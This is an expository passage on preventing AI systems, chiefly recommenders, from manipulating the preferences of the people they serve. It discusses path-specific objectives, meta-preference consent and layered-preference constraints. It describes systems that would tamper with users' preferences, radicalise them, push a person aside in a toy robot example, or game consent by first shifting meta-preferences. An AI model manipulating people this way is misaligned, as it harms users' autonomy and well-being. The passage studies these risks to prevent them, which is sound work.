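A designer can avoid deciding which version of a person to satisfy by not rewarding the system for effects it achieves by changing the person's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of objective path-specific. It is meant for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Preferences are delicate because listing which ones people should have is difficult, and perhaps wrong, for a designer to do.

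The method starts with a causal diagram like the one for user tampering. The designer removes the arrows from the system's actions to the user's preferences, sets those preferences to what they would have been under some default behaviour, and then scores each action in this altered model.

In one illustration of a path-specific objective, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. The robot can push that person into a river. An ordinary learner does so and takes the short way. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person had stayed on the path, so the short way earns nothing and the robot takes the long way.

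If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot does take the short way. It has no incentive to move the person, but it still responds when the person moves. Likewise, a recommender could serve an interest that a user picked up from friends without having an incentive to create that interest. This is an advantage over scoring everything by preferences recorded years ago.

The designer still has to estimate the preferences to fill in. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do this: simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how preferences usually drift, or hold preferences at their current values. All three reduced preference drift by similar amounts in their rerun of the news simulation, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

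The main objection, which the news simulation illustrated, is that removing the incentive doesn't prevent harmful side effects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly robust to such effects, since these views already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also note that the content that most interests someone with a certain world view may happen to radicalise them. The recommender would then radicalise that person simply by serving their current interests well.

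Derek's case is similar. If the system fills in his original ambition, encouraging him to write poetry still gets the highest score. The system has no incentive to control his preferences under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because it gains nothing from the change itself. It does have an incentive for influence under the broader definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, because every best policy changes him. The narrower definition is useful for identifying what training rewards, but the broader one is more useful for predicting what will happen to Derek.

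A path-specific objective is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects it depends on, because nobody can show a person a video and observe how they would act later if the video had changed their situation but not their preferences. The designer has to rely on a simulation or strong assumptions. Someone must also make the ethical choice of which parts of a person to treat as delicate.

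### Asking people which changes they want

A path-specific objective gives no credit for changes that people would welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a recommender cannot tell such changes from manipulation without learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out.

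People can also care how their preferences change. A person may be happy to acquire a taste by trying new things, but object to acquiring it through manipulation. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them so that they could correct it, for example by saying that the few 1970s musicals they watched were a passing interest.

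Asking Bob and Diana what they wish they wanted or believed could distinguish their cases. If Diana wishes, even when tired, that she wanted to exercise, and Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies, their answers will differ although their scores are identical. Carroll and his co-authors acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such wishes, and suggest letting people score changes from one set of preferences to another.

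But a system might change the meta-preferences first and then obtain genuine consent. Ashton and Franklin accept this objection and say nobody knows how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than everyday preferences, which would make it harder. However, if a recommender earned more reward whenever users agreed to a change, training would favour whatever made them agree, and consent could be gamed like other feedback.

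People may also give wrong answers about themselves without being manipulated. According to *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people said that urgency made them want AI help with emails, but urgency did not drive their choices. The paper suggests that people cite urgency because stressful, urgent emails are easier to remember and because urgency sounds like a respectable reason for wanting help. A system that relied on their explanation would offer help with the wrong emails.

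Asking people what they want can change what they want. *Recommended Selves* gives the example of a lawyer who starts to want to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. The article treats this as a normal part of getting to know oneself, which other people's recommendations can help with. It favours recommenders that explain their suggestions and give users control over them, because people may draw false conclusions about themselves from suggestions they don't understand. If a chatbot asked the lawyer the same question, her new ambition would count as influence under the definition used for Bob, though few people would call it manipulation.

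Recent proposals try to combine what people say about themselves with limits on what a system may do to them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for richer models of values and norms, covering institutions as well as AI systems. Kanwal and Tran reply that the paper doesn't explain how to train or control a system so that it follows those values and norms.

In their own proposal, a person's preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within limits that come from meta-preferences. One limit is on conflict between the layers. If D_t is the amount of disagreement between them at step t, the system must keep

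Σ_t γ^t D_t ≤ ε,

where γ reduces the weight of later conflict and ε is the amount of conflict allowed. (This ε has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a data distribution.) For example, an assistant that helped someone earn more money for their family, but left them no time to spend with that family, would increase the conflict between their goals and their values.

A second limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret the outcome too much. Another restricts how far the system may move someone compared with a baseline policy. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay "epistemically grounded", which counts against shaping them through distorted beliefs, and want the system to empower people under uncertainty. They present this as a sketch and have not trained a system with it.

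Some of these limits would do little to protect Bob. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so a converted Bob would approve of his conversion, just as he would under Paul and Sunstein's test. The limit on inner conflict might not stop the conversion either, because a convinced conspiracy theorist can have wants, goals and values that don't conflict. The limit on total influence could protect him if it were strict enough, but if it applied equally to everyone, it would also prevent the trainer from helping Diana. Epistemic grounding looks more promising, because conspiracy theories would distort Bob's beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana. But the system or its designer would then have to judge which beliefs are distorted.
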